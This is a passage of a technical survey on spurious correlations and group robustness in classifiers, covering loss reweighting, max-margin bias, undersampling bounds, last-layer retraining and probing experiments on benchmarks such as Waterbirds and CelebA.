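A model with two features can be solved exactly and shows which losses a new last layer can repair. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature $c$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1, so its sign usually matches the label. The spurious feature $s$ equals $y$ in 95% of the training examples and $-y$ in the other 5%, and within each label it is independent of $c$. Examples with $s = y$ form the two majority groups, like birds on their usual background, and those with $s = -y$ form the two minority groups.

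Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the label:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1 \mid c, s)}{P(y=-1 \mid c, s)} = 2c + s\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2c + 2.94\,s$$

The term $2c$ comes from the ratio of two normal densities with means +1 and −1. Predicting +1 whenever the sum is positive gives the highest average accuracy any classifier can reach on the training mixture. When $y = +1$ and $s = +1$, the prediction is right if $c$ exceeds −1.47, which has probability 99.3%. When $y = +1$ and $s = -1$, $c$ has to exceed +1.47, which has probability 31.8%. The same probabilities hold for $y = -1$ with the sign of $s$ reversed.

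| Classifier | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average on the training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2c + 2.94s$ | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% |
| $2c + s$ | 93.3% | 69.1% | 92.1% |
| $2c$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Balancing the groups replaces 95% with 50% in the formula, so the logarithm becomes zero and the best classifier's score is $2c$, which ignores the spurious feature. The prior correction reaches the same rule by subtracting $2.94s$ from the score. No classifier that uses only $c$ and $s$ has higher worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the mean of the four group accuracies, and that mean is the accuracy on an equal mixture of the groups, which is at most 84.1%.

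The gain for the minority groups comes with a 12-point drop in average accuracy on the training mixture. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used, because the original rule still makes fewer errors overall if $s$ agrees with the label in more than about 77% of the new cases.

Suppose next that the classifier moves to a new site where the core signal is half as strong for one group, the examples with $y = +1$ and $s = -1$. Their core feature now has mean 0.5 instead of 1, and the rule $2c$ gets only 69.1% of them right. Balanced data from the old site contain no information about this change, and even labelled data from the new site would not undo it. The rule $2c - s$ raises the affected group's accuracy to 84.1% but lowers that of both majority groups to 69.1%. The best compromise, $2c - 0.5s$, has a worst-group accuracy of 77.3%. New weights on these two features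 can spread the loss across groups but cannot remove it, because $c$ has lost some of the information that separated this group from the examples with $y = -1$ and $s = -1$.

### Why loss weights fade

The calculation assumed unlimited data, which no classifier can fit perfectly because the classes overlap. A large network with a finite training set can fit every example, and then weights on the loss behave very differently. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with parameters $\theta$ that minimizes a weighted logistic loss:

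$$\sum_i q_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i \theta^\top x_i}\big)$$

Suppose the data are *separable*, meaning that some $\theta$ classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying such a $\theta$ by a larger constant always lowers the loss, so there is no finite minimum and gradient descent makes $\theta$ longer without end. Write $\theta = Ru$, where $R$ is its length and $u$ its direction, and let $m_i = y_i u^\top x_i$ be the *margin* of example $i$, which measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large $R$, each term of the loss is close to

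$$q_i\, e^{-R m_i} = e^{-R\,\left(m_i - \frac{\log q_i}{R}\right)}$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as a change of $\log q_i / R$ in the margin. Giving the 56 waterbirds on land as much total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land takes a factor of 62, whose logarithm is 4.1. At $R = 10$ this is worth 0.41 units of margin, and at $R = 1{,}000$ it is worth 0.004. Meanwhile the example with the smallest margin comes to dominate the sum. The direction settles on the one that makes this smallest margin as large as possible:

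$$\hat u = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\; \min_i\; y_i u^\top x_i$$

This is the *maximum-margin classifier*, and $q_i$ does not appear in it. The weights influence how training gets there but not where it ends.

Byrd and Lipton reported the effect in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), where the influence of the weights diminished during training in networks without regularization. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained it formally for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Group DRO changes its weights at every step, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the effect still occurs, at least for linear models. Their theorem covers any scheme whose weights converge to positive values, provided that the inputs are linearly independent, the learning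 rate is small and training runs long enough.

With a squared loss, every gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to $\theta$, whatever the weights are, and only one value of $\theta$ reachable this way fits all the labels exactly. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, training with fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same values for all 784 parameters.

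This result is less certain for real networks. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide fully connected networks trained with the squared loss, in a regime where the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. They have no such theorem for the logistic loss without regularization, because the growing weights break the approximation. The theory is consistent with Group DRO's failure on CelebA under ordinary settings, but it does not prove that a ResNet must behave this way.

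### What the maximum-margin solution relies on

The loss of the example weights matters because the maximum-margin classifier often doesn't rely on the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Among classifiers that fit all the data with a fixed margin, the maximum-margin solution has the smallest parameter norm, and memorizing individual examples increases that norm. Out of 1,000 training examples in the two-feature model, a rule based on $s$ alone errs on about 50, while a rule based on $c$ alone errs on about 159, so relying on the spurious feature leaves fewer examples to memorize.

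Their theorem adds a very large number of pure noise features to essentially the same model, which gives the classifier something to memorize with. It assumes that the majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, that there are at least 100 minority examples, that the core feature is at least as noisy as $c$, and that the spurious feature has almost no noise. With high probability, the maximum-margin classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Take the noise features away, let the data grow without limit, and reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below one quarter. (For the core feature used above it would be 15.9%, since the solution is again $2c$.)

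The same pattern appeared on images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CelebA with reweighted groups and varied its width. The narrowest network could not fit the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

In this theorem the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature gives a classifier useful extra information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked whether trained classifiers would still rely on the spurious feature if they did not need that information. They studied only deliberately easy tasks, in which the core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes only two values in training,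 is independent of the core features within each class, and reaches the classifier as a separate input. Linear classifiers still learned to rely on it, through two mechanisms.

The *geometric skew* arises because a larger dataset takes larger weights to separate. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on images of digits and small photographs, and they take it as given rather than derive it. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the smallest weight length with which the core features alone can classify the whole training set with a margin of 1, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the length needed for the minority examples alone. A classifier can save weight by letting the spurious feature handle the majority and using the core features mainly for the minority. With $r = \|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and a spurious feature of ±1, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ that the maximum-margin classifier puts on that feature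 satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r = 1$ and the upper bound allows no positive weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the spurious feature. If $r$ is below 1/16, the lower bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds one half. Flipping the spurious feature then changes the score by $2w_{\text{sp}} > 1$, which is enough to misclassify majority examples that had a margin of 1.

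The *statistical skew* appears even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. In a simple example, the data has four distinct points, with a core feature equal to $y$ and a spurious feature that agrees with $y$ in a share $p$ of the examples. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature whatever $p$ is, but gradient descent gives it weight in the first steps, when all examples have similar losses and the gradient on the spurious weight is proportional to $2p - 1$. Under an exponential loss, that weight settles at $\tfrac12 \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.47 for $p = 0.95$, while the core weight grows only like the logarithm of the training time $t$. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 would take about 1,600 times as much training, and actual runs are similarly slow. Nagarajan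 and colleagues prove bounds of this form for every easy task without a geometric skew.

One experiment isolated the statistical effect in neural networks by starting with image datasets that had equally many majority and minority examples, then copying the majority images until the ratio was 10 to 1. The copies add no new points to separate, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Networks trained with the copies still depended more on the spurious feature than networks trained without them.

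In the four-point example, weighting the groups equally makes the initial gradient along the spurious feature zero, so the statistical skew never develops. The geometric skew remains because it is a property of the maximum-margin solution. A reweighted network can therefore look robust for part of its training and lose that robustness later.

### When weights still matter

The argument that the weights lose their influence assumes that the model can separate the data, that the loss has an exponential tail (or is a squared loss fitted exactly), and that training runs to convergence. If any of these conditions fails, the weights keep some influence.

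*Early stopping* removes the last. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the standard loss, it distinguished the two large classes by step 40, separated large from small classes by step 150, and distinguished the two small classes only at step 183. With reweighting, it had improved on all four by about step 70.

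Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the features of each example are free parameters and the loss is squared. The model learns each distinction between classes in a time inversely proportional to its strength in the label data. If a large class has $R$ times as many examples as a small one, distinctions among the small classes take roughly $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn, or about three times for $R = 10$. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size cancel this factor. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution. The analysis concerns classes rather than groups with a spurious attribute, so it explains why there is a useful window for stopping but does not give the stopping time for a dataset such as CelebA.

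*Regularization* keeps the parameters from growing without limit, but the penalty has to be strong. For wide networks and a squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularized standard training by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A penalty that leaves the training fit nearly perfect therefore barely changes the predictions. This is consistent with Group DRO needing a strong penalty on CelebA.

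Another option, which Zhai and colleagues point to, is a loss that decays like a power of the margin, $m^{-\alpha}$, instead of exponentially. Weighting an example by $q$ then acts like multiplying its margin by $q^{-1/\alpha}$, and this factor does not shrink as the parameters grow.

Subsampling works even on separable data because it changes which examples the classifier must separate. Once the groups are equal in size, a rule based on the spurious feature has to memorize half the data, so the classifier favors the core feature, which requires less memorization. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a wide network on only 3.4% of the training images and got a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, a narrow one trained on all the images, had a worst-group error of 25.6%.

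The remaining exception matters most for post-hoc adaptation. A network can fit its training set perfectly and still have features that do not make *held-out* data separable. If the new last layer cannot fit every held-out example, its loss has a finite minimum that depends on the weights, as in the two-feature model. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses this case for two classes whose features are normal with unit variance. It uses a squared loss and lets the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\delta = d/n$ below 1.

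If $\pi_+$ is the share of the rarer class and $\pi_-$ that of the commoner one, the usual weight on the rarer class is $\pi_-/\pi_+$. The weight that equalizes the two error rates is larger:

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the better one is 7. The formula requires $\delta < 2\pi_+$, meaning fewer than twice as many features as rare examples. Beyond that point, the rare class has the higher error no matter how large its weight is. The weight $\tilde\rho$ also minimizes the larger of the two class errors, assuming that raising a class's weight always lowers its error and raises the other's. This assumption held in the paper's simulations.

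Their formulas also let us compare weighting with discarding data. Suppose the class means lie four standard deviations apart, with the same 20% and the same $\delta$. Unlimited data would give an error of 2.3% in each class. The best weights give 5.5%, and cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one gives 9.1%, because a smaller sample makes the boundary noisier. Weighting therefore does better than subsampling here, the reverse of what was reported for separable data.

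Some held-out sets fall outside this regime. DFR on Waterbirds has more features than held-out images, so its $\delta$ is above 1. For real images, Stromberg and colleagues replace the nominal number of features with an effective dimension. On CelebA, using straight hair instead of blond hair as the label, they found that smaller retraining sets needed larger weights on the rare class, as the formula predicts.

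Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, arrive at what looks like the opposite advice. In their linear regression model, two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts, $a_0$ and $a_1$. One group has share $p_{\text{tr}}$ in training and $p_{\text{te}}$ in the test. For large $n$, the best share to give it through the weights is approximately

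$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+\eta}\,p_{\text{te}} + \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,p_{\text{tr}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}\cdot\frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(a_1-a_0)^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best share lies between the training and test shares, so the correction should stop short of full balance. Heavy weights on a few examples make the fitted model depend on the accidents of those examples. With 50 features, 1,000 examples, unit noise, intercepts one unit apart and a group that grows from 5% to 50%, the formula gives 27%. With 10,000 examples it gives 46%.

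The disagreement comes from different goals. Holstege and colleagues minimize the average squared error on the test mixture, accepting some bias to reduce noise, whereas Stromberg and colleagues minimize the error of the worse class. Both answers approach the ordinary ratio of shares as the data grow relative to the number of features. With little data, that ratio is conventional but not optimal, which is a good reason to tune the weights.

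### How many minority examples are needed

Better weights cannot supply missing information about the minority. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, set a limit on how well any algorithm can perform. They measure *excess risk*, the error rate beyond that of the best possible classifier, on a test set drawn half from the majority and half from the minority.

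In their version of label shift, the groups are the two classes, and only the class shares change. The input is a single number between 0 and 1. The density of each class is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it cannot change faster than the input does, and the algorithm knows which group each training example came from. For any algorithm $\mathcal A$ there is then some pair of class distributions on which

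$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{excess risk}(\mathcal A)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{600}\; n_{\min}^{-1/3}$$

The number of majority examples does not appear because classifying an input correctly requires knowing which of the two classes is denser at that point. Infinitely many majority examples would determine one density exactly but provide no information about the other.

A simple method attains this rate. It discards majority examples until the classes are equal in size, divides the interval into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins and predicts the more common label in each. Narrower bins follow the densities more closely but contain fewer examples, and balancing these two sources of error gives the power −1/3. Halving the excess risk at this rate takes eight times as many minority examples. The theorem establishes the rate and which examples count towards it, but its constant is far too small to predict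 actual accuracies. For 56 minority examples, the bound is 0.04 percentage points.

For *group shift*, Chatterji and colleagues assume that the two groups have different inputs but that the probability of a label given the input is the same in both, and again 1-Lipschitz. Let $\tau$ be the overlap of the two input distributions, from 0 when they share no inputs to 1 when they are identical. The bound becomes

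$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{excess risk}(\mathcal A)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

The expression in the inner brackets acts as an effective sample size. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, it is 200 at zero overlap, 299 at an overlap of 0.01 and 5,150 at an overlap of 0.5. Majority examples help only where minority inputs also occur. If the groups occupy separate regions, an algorithm can learn almost nothing about one region from labels in the other. When the overlap is large, the bound does not rule out methods that beat undersampling, which discards useful majority data.

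Chatterji and colleagues started with a training set of 2,500 cat photos and 500 dog photos. Adding only dog photos raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cat photos helped little or not at all and sometimes lowered accuracy. The experiment used only one dataset, and the imbalance was between classes, not in a spurious attribute.

Minimax optimality concerns the hardest case, so other methods can still outperform undersampling on particular datasets. In results that Chatterji and colleagues collected from earlier work, undersampling reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, while the best method reached 78.0%. To do better than the bound, an algorithm needs some structure beyond smoothness that connects the minority to the majority.

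### The ceiling for last-layer retraining

*Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) assumes a good deal of such structure to obtain an exact answer. One of its results, however, holds for any loss and any distribution. With unlimited data, upweighting the groups and downsampling them minimize the same expected loss, because a group with share $\pi_g$ and a weight proportional to $1/\pi_g$ contributes as much as it would in a balanced sample. The differences described above between the two methods therefore come from finite data.

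For the accuracy itself they need four assumptions about the frozen features:

- Within each group, the features follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in every group.
- The two classes are equally common, and the two minority groups have equal shares $\pi_0$.
- The difference between the class means, $\Delta_D$, is the same for both attribute values.
- The direction that separates the classes is orthogonal to the direction that separates the attribute values, once distances are measured relative to $\Sigma$.

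Under these assumptions, and with a squared loss, balanced last-layer retraining reaches a worst-group accuracy of

$$\text{WGA} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\Delta_D\|}{2}\right), \qquad \|\Delta_D\|^2 = \Delta_D^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_D$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The length $\|\Delta_D\|$ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. At a distance of 2, as for the core feature $c$, the result is the familiar 84.1%.

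The strength of the attribute does not enter the formula, but it strongly affects standard training. With the classes 2 standard deviations apart and the minority groups together making up 5% of the data, the formulas of Welfert and colleagues give standard retraining a worst-group accuracy of 57.7% when the attribute values are also 2 standard deviations apart. This drops to 23.2% when the attribute values are 4 standard deviations apart, while balanced retraining stays at 84.1% in both cases. A highly visible background therefore does not prevent correction on balanced data, provided the core direction exists separately in the features.

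On real features, which satisfy none of the assumptions exactly, Welfert and colleagues retrained the last layer on held-out data with a strong L1 penalty. The worst-group error on CelebA was 56.7% without balancing, 21.7% with upweighting and 19.3% with downsampling. The last two figures are close, given that downsampling varied by about 3 points between runs.

The paper also shows that, in finite samples with $k$ features, the squared error in the fitted parameters shrinks like $k/n$ for upweighting and like $k/n_{\min}$ for downsampling. The better rate for upweighting does not contradict the minimax bound. The minority is a fixed share of the data in this model, so the two rates differ only by a constant factor, and the methods converged at similar speeds in simulations. The Gaussian model also has the same class difference for both attribute values, so majority examples directly show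 how to classify the minority, which they do not in the minimax setting.

The assumption that this difference is shared is the one most likely to fail when the site changes. Halving the core signal of a single group, as in the example at the start, leaves the class means 1.5 standard deviations apart for one attribute value and 2 for the other. The ceiling for the affected pair of groups is then $\Phi(0.75)$, or 77.3%. If the signal halves for both labels, the distance is 1 and the ceiling is 69.1%, whatever weights the last layer uses. Retraining can rotate and shift the boundary, but it cannot change $\|\Delta_D\|$, which depends only on the frozen features and the new data.

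## Probing experiments: what the frozen features contain

The best accuracy that last-layer retraining can reach depends on how well the frozen features separate the classes, which researchers estimate with a *probe*. They train a new last layer on balanced data, as in DFR, and use its worst-group accuracy on test data to measure the quality of the features. Because the attribute does not predict the label in balanced data, the new classifier can score well only if the features contain the core information in a form that a linear rule can use. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used such probes in a large comparison of training methods and networks, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

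Researchers also routinely use linear probes to test large image models, but in a different form. *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates a model trained on unlabelled images by fitting a linear layer on the ImageNet training set and reporting its accuracy on the validation set. That accuracy is an average over photographs in which objects mostly appear in their usual surroundings, so a classifier can score well partly by recognizing the surroundings.

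A low probe score on balanced data could mean that the network discarded the core information, that it holds the information in a form only a nonlinear classifier could use, or that the balanced sample is too small for the probe to find it. A high score applies only to groups that still look as they did in the balanced sample.

A probe can also be trained to predict the attribute instead of the label. Izmailov and colleagues predicted the background of Waterbirds images from the features of a trained ResNet-50 and reached about 91% worst-group accuracy, much the same as when predicting the bird type. The features therefore contain information about both the background and the bird.

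### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues ran their grey-background test on several models, each trained on a version of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the label. In the most extreme version, they removed every bird on an unusual background, so the background predicted the label perfectly.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
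|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The model trained on a perfect correlation between bird and background did very badly on ordinary images, but it recognized birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the model trained on balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the background the label and the bird the spurious cue. With a perfect correlation in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

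The class scores suggest why removing the misleading part helps so much. In a model trained on Waterbirds, the score for a complete image is close to the sum of the scores for its two parts:

$$s(\text{image}) \approx s(\text{bird}) + s(\text{background})$$

The bird and the background contribute almost independently, much like the terms of $2c + 2.94s$ in the two-feature model. A misleading background outweighs the evidence from the bird but does not remove it.

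Removing the background also makes the task easier. The model trained only on grey images could not have learned the spurious cue, but it still lost 20 points on ordinary images, presumably because it had never had to pick out a bird from a scene. A better test is a probe on complete images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks without any minority examples, froze them, and fitted the last layer on a group-balanced sample that included the withheld examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, from 66.0% to 73.0% on MultiNLI and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

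These networks all started from pretrained weights, so the core features may come from pretraining rather than from the benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources for the image datasets and refitted the last layer on balanced validation data in each case.

| Training of the features | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
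| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features come from ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues obtained a similar 88.2% from a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, and 94% from ConvNext Large, a larger network whose pretraining data include many of the bird types as classes. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. CelebA is more informative because its training set is much larger, large enough for a network to learn usable core features from scratch despite the correlation with gender.

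### Networks that ignore the core feature

The experiments on the *Dominoes* datasets use no pretraining and a much simpler spurious cue. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. The vehicles come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and are the hardest to tell apart. In training, the top digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images.

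Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from random weights on each version. When the match was perfect, the network used only the top digit and scored 0% in the worst group. Blacking out the top half at test time would not show what the network had learned about the bottom half, because a black square resembles a 1 more than a 0, so they fitted a logistic regression to its features on balanced data. With a 95% or 99% match, the regression's worst-group accuracy nearly equalled that of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. With a perfect match, it was still high when the bottom halves showed digits or clothing, but not when they showed vehicles.

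A control experiment weakens the result for perfect correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on only the top halves, which don't contain the core feature, and then fitted a last layer to its features on complete images. Its accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing would give about 50%. Networks trained on complete images with perfect correlation did better than this only for digits, at 99%. Features that distinguish 0 from 1 are evidently general enough to distinguish a coat from a dress, so a high probe score isn't proof that the network learned anything about clothing from the complete images. When the halves matched in 99% of the training images, networks trained on complete images scored higher than the control in all three versions, so one exception in a hundred was enough for them to learn the core feature, even though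 they still relied more on the other one.

Features can also deteriorate gradually as the correlation becomes stronger. In *ColorMNIST*, a small network classifies handwritten digits into five pairs, and each pair has a colour that usually goes with it. A network trained without the correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. The table gives the results for networks trained with the correlation.

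| Share of digits in the usual colour | Before retraining | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

In every row, the last layer was fitted on a validation set with random colours, so the drop from 93.8% to 77.3% must come from the features. Most of the damage from a moderate correlation is in the last layer, but a nearly perfect one also harms the features, and a new last layer cannot repair that harm.

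### Standard and robust training

If standard training produces adequate features, methods such as Group DRO may owe their higher worst-group accuracy to the last layer alone. In *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness*, Madras and Zemel (2021) built on Menon and colleagues' finding that models with poor subgroup performance can still contain useful information about the subgroups. They compared the representations learned by various robust training methods and found them practically identical. They also tried a range of post-hoc procedures on these representations and found that the results depended above all on the distribution of the validation set used for the correction. Clustering-based methods looked promising.

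Izmailov and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets: the four standard benchmarks, satellite images and chest X-rays. They tested standard training against Group DRO and training with reweighted classes or groups, wherever the group labels allowed it. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After they refitted the last layer on balanced data, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Once both had a new last layer, no robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points on any dataset. Except on the satellite images, refitting did not improve the best Group DRO models, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

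The probes also help explain why early stopping matters. Models trained with Group DRO or reweighting often lost worst-group accuracy late in training, as the theory of fading loss weights predicts. Retraining the last layer brought the late models back to about the level of the early ones, so the features had kept the core information while the classifier had shifted towards the spurious cue. Similarly, when Kirichenko and colleagues trained models on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, regularization, batch size and image augmentation, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before last-layer retraining and only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards.

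Equal probe scores show that a linear classifier can use two networks' features about equally well for this task, but the features themselves may differ. The scores may also be similar partly because every image network in the comparison began with ImageNet weights. Those weights alone are enough for 88% on Waterbirds, which leaves little room for one training method to learn better features than another. The finding is stronger for datasets where further training improved the features more.

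The choice of network and pretraining mattered much more than the choice of training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and the X-rays. Except on the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly in line with average accuracy before it. Their best ConvNext models, with standard training followed by DFR, reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. On the X-rays, retraining often did not help, perhaps because the original last layer already weighted the features well.

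Some training choices damaged the features. *MixUp*, which trains the network on blends of two images, lowered the score on the satellite images from 42% to 30%, although it helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes such detailed images too hard to learn from.

The satellite dataset is also the only one of the six with a deliberate shift over time, and its validation images come from the same later period as its test images. A last layer fitted on the validation images can therefore adapt to the new period, which is how Izmailov and colleagues explain the gain over Group DRO on this dataset. Even with this help, the best network they tried reached only 50.6% accuracy in the worst region. That is far above chance for a task with 62 classes, but recent balanced data did not make up for what the features lacked.

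### Mixed neurons and earlier layers

A new last layer can give each feature, or *neuron*, a different weight, but if a neuron responds to both the core and the spurious feature, the layer cannot separate the two responses. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such neurons in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images in their data show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets. They then trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way and applied DFR with 60 validation images per group.

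| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average over test images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, and they report that group's rise from 64.4% to 85.8% as the worst-group gain. By the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so the gain is 13 points instead of 21. Retraining also moved part of the error from missed cancers to false alarms.

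The group accuracies also raise doubts about how much the original model relied on the patches. It recognized malignant lesions equally badly with and without a patch, whereas a model that treated patches as conclusive evidence of a benign lesion would have misclassified nearly all the malignant lesions that had one. Much of its bias towards "benign" may have arisen because only 12% of the training images were malignant. After retraining, the model classified both benign and malignant lesions more accurately with a patch than without, possibly because the new layer learned to distinguish the patches pasted onto malignant images from the real ones on benign images. That cue would be useless in a clinic.

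To see which parts of an image influence the prediction, Le and colleagues drew *class activation maps*, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a class score. Retraining shifted the highlighted region from the patch to the lesion in some images, but in others the patch still contributed. The L1 penalty set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the neurons it removed responded mainly to patches or image borders, and some of those with large weights responded only to the lesion. Others with large weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

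A large weight on a mixed neuron does not prove that the classifier still depends on the patch, because other neurons could cancel its response. The maps come from selected examples, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that results on this dataset may not carry over to others. Still, their observation shows how last-layer retraining could fail even if the features contain all the core information. If every neuron that responds to the lesion also responds to the patch, there may be no set of weights that separates the two cleanly.

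The network may also have lost useful information from its earlier layers before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore gave the classifier the features of all layers. They joined these into one list, fitted a linear classifier to balanced data with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, and kept only the features with the largest weights. They then fitted a new classifier to the selected features, again on balanced data.

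| Dataset | DFR on the last layer | DFR on selected features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (medical images) | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |

The evidence that the last layer had lost useful information is modest. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs, and on Waterbirds the extra features hurt performance. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but it only raises the result to the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with the last layer alone. Most of the selected features also came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected the features on unbalanced data, more of them came from early layers, perhaps because simple spurious cues are easy to detect there.

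### How the fit affects the score

Differences of two or three points between sets of features are hard to interpret, because a probe's score also depends on how one fits it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied how the scale of the features influences the result. The directions in feature space along which the data vary differ greatly in their variance $\lambda_j$. Let $v_j$ be the effect on the classifier's score of moving one standard deviation along direction $j$. The usual penalty on the squared weights is then

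$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\tau$ sets its strength. Using a direction with 100 times the variance costs a hundredth of the penalty for the same effect on the score. If the background accounts for much of the variance and the bird for little, the classifier prefers the background even when the bird is equally informative. The maximum-margin classifier has the same preference, because it also looks for the smallest weights that fit the data.

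*Whitening* removes differences in scale by rotating and rescaling the features until all directions are uncorrelated and have variance one. Holstege and colleagues prove a theorem about its effect on an artificial dataset with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than examples. In one of their examples, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature, so an ordinary probe tends to rely on it. With whitening, the limiting weights in their theorem give the spurious feature only about 2% as much influence on the score as the core feature.

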